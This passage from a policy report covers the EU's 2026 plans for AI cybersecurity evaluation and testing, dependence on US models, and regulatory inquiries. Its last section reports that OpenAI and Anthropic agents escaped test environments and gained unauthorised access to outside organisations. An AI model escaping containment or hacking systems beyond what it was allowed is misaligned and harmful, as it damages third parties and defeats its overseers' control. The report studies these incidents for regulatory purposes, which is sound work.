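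Providers without a grant could still use tools others develop, but the ECCC has mainly planned for other users. Projects under the €45 million topic must offer to license their tools "under favourable market conditions" to cyber hubs, incident-response teams and public authorities. They have no similar obligation to providers of high-risk AI. The toolkits for small firms should be easier to get. They could help the chlorine-dosing firm protect its own network, but they are not meant for testing whether an attacker could manipulate the dosing model.

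The national centres could fill part of this gap, but their services vary widely. Only six of 18 national-centre projects had deployed technical tools by the end of 2025. The Icelandic centre deployed ten of the 19 tools, and most of the roughly 320 users were on platforms run by the Luxembourg centre. One project built a platform to pass grants on to small Bulgarian firms. A provider in a country whose centre offers nothing similar would have to join a European consortium or pay for its own testing.

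## Who builds Europe's capacity to research and test AI security

The European Commission leads most of the EU's plans for researching and testing AI security, and ENISA does much of the practical work. The ECCC supports one project. This division comes from the Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence of 7 July 2026, which gives ENISA a named role in six of its nine key actions and the ECCC a named role in one.

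Three of the planned projects are easy to confuse. Suppose a new general-purpose model is good at finding weaknesses in software, and a water company wants to know what that means for its network:

- **Evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities:** experts find out whether the model could help someone attack the water company, and whether the provider's safeguards would prevent it.
- **Testing AI for defenders:** the company's own security staff try the model on a simulated network to see whether it helps them find weaknesses and respond to attacks.
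- **Developing new tools:** companies and researchers build an AI system that helps repair the weaknesses.

| | EU evaluation capacity | Secure testing platform | Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | Commission | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Commission, with ECCC support and in cooperation with ENISA |
| Main users | Model providers and the AI Office | Critical infrastructure operators and public authorities | Companies and researchers, later security teams |
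| Money | No amount in the plan | No amount in the plan; participants pay their own costs | No amount in the plan |
| Legal effect | Supports compliance with the AI Act but cannot certify it | None under the AI Act | None |
| Planned date | 2027 | Last quarter of 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Status | Call apparently not open by early December 2026 | Under construction in October 2026 | Apparently not launched by early December 2026 |

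The other six actions cover access to advanced models, security guidance, faster handling of vulnerabilities, the security of open-source software, computing power and training.

### The evaluation capacity

Providers that follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use qualified outside evaluators when they assess large-scale risks under Article 55. The EU capacity would be one such evaluator, measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The provider would use the results to manage the risks. Under the code, the provider must also send any available outside evaluation to the AI Office with its own report on the model.

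The capacity would not be a conformity assessment body. A favourable evaluation would not certify that a model complies with the AI Act, and the AI Office could still find a breach. A firm that sells a chlorine-dosing system would still have to carry out its own conformity assessment, and the capacity would do little to help it.

The Commission wants AI model evaluators inside the EU because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based elsewhere. A European evaluator would give providers and the AI Office another choice and could warn them early about new risks in biology as well as cybersecurity.

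Being in the EU will not guarantee an evaluator access to the models, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading American developers have so far favoured evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They may be less willing to work with an evaluator set up to inform a regulator. This difference matters less under the code, because a provider that follows it must also hand over British evaluations if they are available. But technology companies dispute whether the AI Act's rules apply before a model goes on the market, which is when an evaluation would be most useful.

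The Commission has given inconsistent dates for the project. In its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026), it expects the capacity to be operational in 2027, but in the accompanying factsheet (European Commission, 2026), it lists the launch of the call under 2027. If the Commission opens the call in early 2027 and takes as long as the ECCC did with its July 2024 call, the winners may not sign until late 2027 or 2028.

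When it presented the plan, the Commission also did not specify which models the evaluators would assess (eWeek, *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*). The AI Office has begun some preparation by inviting experts to a workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

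Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office has also issued a tender for outside technical help with AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own (European Commission).

### The testing platform

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, are building a platform where defenders can test how well AI scans for vulnerabilities, helps repair them and responds to incidents. Participants will bring their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. ENISA is to control access to the platform, in coordination with the JRC, and combine the results.

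The platform will include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a mistake cannot damage real equipment. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges and build new ones only in sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may receive combined test results in return. This could help a large energy company considerably, but probably not a small water company with no security team and no subscription to an advanced model, unless someone else ran the tests for it.

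The Commission keeps the platform separate from evaluations under the AI Act because the two need different skills and resources. A model that quickly finds flaws in a mock water network would do well on the platform, but the same ability could count as a serious risk in an evaluation. The platform's results would therefore be useful to the AI Office. The plan does not provide a way for ENISA to share them, although nothing in it appears to prevent this.

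The platform was still under construction in October 2026, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). ENISA and the JRC had already begun testing models separately. ENISA was testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The JRC was studying Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. But safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, according to a Commission official, so the tests are a poor substitute for the planned evaluation capacity.

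### The Grand Challenge and the ECCC's place

The Grand Challenge is a competition to develop AI that helps security teams repair vulnerabilities. The Commission chose this subject because AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which helps attackers. Competitors are to test promising systems in realistic conditions before organisations across Europe can use them.

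The idea came partly from a group of European professors, who called for a competition in a May 2026 open letter described in HSD Foundation's *AIxCC Launches Call for Support* (2026). They wanted teams to study how attackers might use AI in future, build defensive systems and train experts. The Commission's version concentrates on repair, which gives competitors a clearer goal but may produce less knowledge about new kinds of attack.

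The Commission has not specified in the plan how the ECCC will support the Grand Challenge. The centre's existing work suggests that it would help organise the competition or fund participants. In that case, it would shape AI security research by choosing and paying for projects, while others do the research and testing. The Grand Challenge is also an investment in AI for security, which already gets most of the ECCC's AI money.

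The ECCC could still become more important, because the Commission has not said which EU programme will pay for the evaluation capacity. If the money came from the cybersecurity part of Digital Europe, the ECCC would probably run the call, and member states would have a vote on a project that mainly serves the AI Office.

### Recommendations and dependence on US models

Critics say the plan consists mostly of recommendations. Bertuzzi calls it a patchwork of existing rules and new initiatives that offers little else except an attempt to negotiate early access to American models. The plan has no legal force, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports.

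Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered that the EU already has the laws it needs and should enforce them. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she called the AI Act "the world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI. Her answer is reasonable for supervising model providers, where the AI Office has binding powers, but weaker for the testing platform and the Grand Challenge, which need money and willing participants.

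Existing law also does little to give European defenders access to American models. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the company initially restricted who could use it. The EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. ENISA gained access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*).

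In 2026 the US government also imposed and later withdrew export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. European customers could not use the models while the restrictions were in force, The Record reports.

The Commission's main response is a European Blueprint for structured access, due in the last quarter of 2026. In it, the Commission and ENISA will set out which European organisations should get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, how to identify those organisations and what security conditions they should meet. The Blueprint will also contain emergency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws access. Separately, the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states.

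The blueprint will not create new obligations for providers. The AI Office can demand access to a model to supervise its provider, but it cannot use that power to get the model for a water company's security team. The company's access would still depend on the provider's decision and on US export policy.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about which kind of foreign dependence matters most. In May 2026 the main political groups warned about relying on foreign companies for advanced models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, argued in July that the infrastructure behind the models was the bigger problem. If she is right, a European model running on American cloud services would do little to reduce the dependence.

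Virkkunen accepts that Europe cannot rely only on foreign technology for its security. She argues that building European frontier models will be expensive but not building them will cost more. The Commission puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private sources. The plan mentions €200 million for AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for strategic defence technology start-ups. Together, these equal about one day of Meta's expected capital spending in 2026, based on The Record's figures. The Commission's reply therefore does not refute the criticism. For the next few years, Europe's defenders will probably have to use American models or open ones, many of them Chinese.

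### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. These incidents concern model evaluation and supervision, so the AI Office should lead on them under the plan's division of work.

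On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). By then OpenAI's models had been involved in another incident, this time targeting a German website.

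OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) attributes this account to Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests concern how the companies contain and test their models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts who advise the office, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission).

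#### Does the research exemption apply?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market or into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is not settled whether the exemption applies here, because the companies planned contained tests but the agents acted on real systems.

Some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Act because OpenAI had not released the models and was still testing them. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If the Commission decides that internal use does count, the exemption would not protect the companies.

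Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, argues that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves a controlled environment. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but the wording leaves unclear what happens when a contained test accidentally becomes a real attack. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation soon. He says the law needs an update if the exemption covers such cases.

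The Commission may also have a narrower argument. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine whether the companies took the risk of escape seriously enough, but it would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied during such research.

#### What each body can do

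The AI Office can investigate both companies under the AI Act, and refusing to provide information can itself lead to a fine. The Commission can also request that a model be restricted or recalled, but a company that refused would mainly face a fine, and people might still find the model online. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot remove a model from the European market and can only impose fines. That overlooks the power to request a restriction or recall, but his practical concern remains.

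ENISA can provide technical advice, and the Commission says it is working with the agency on the incidents. ENISA could also warn other organisations about the methods the agents used. It cannot investigate or punish OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act. ENISA's testing platform will face a related risk, since participants may use it to run capable AI agents against simulated networks. ENISA and the JRC will need to make sure that those agents cannot reach real networks.

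The ECCC has no part in the inquiries. It could fund research on safer test environments, but SecureAI mainly covers attacks on AI systems, not agents that escape from tests. A future work programme could cover such escapes, but the results would come too late for the current cases.

Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.
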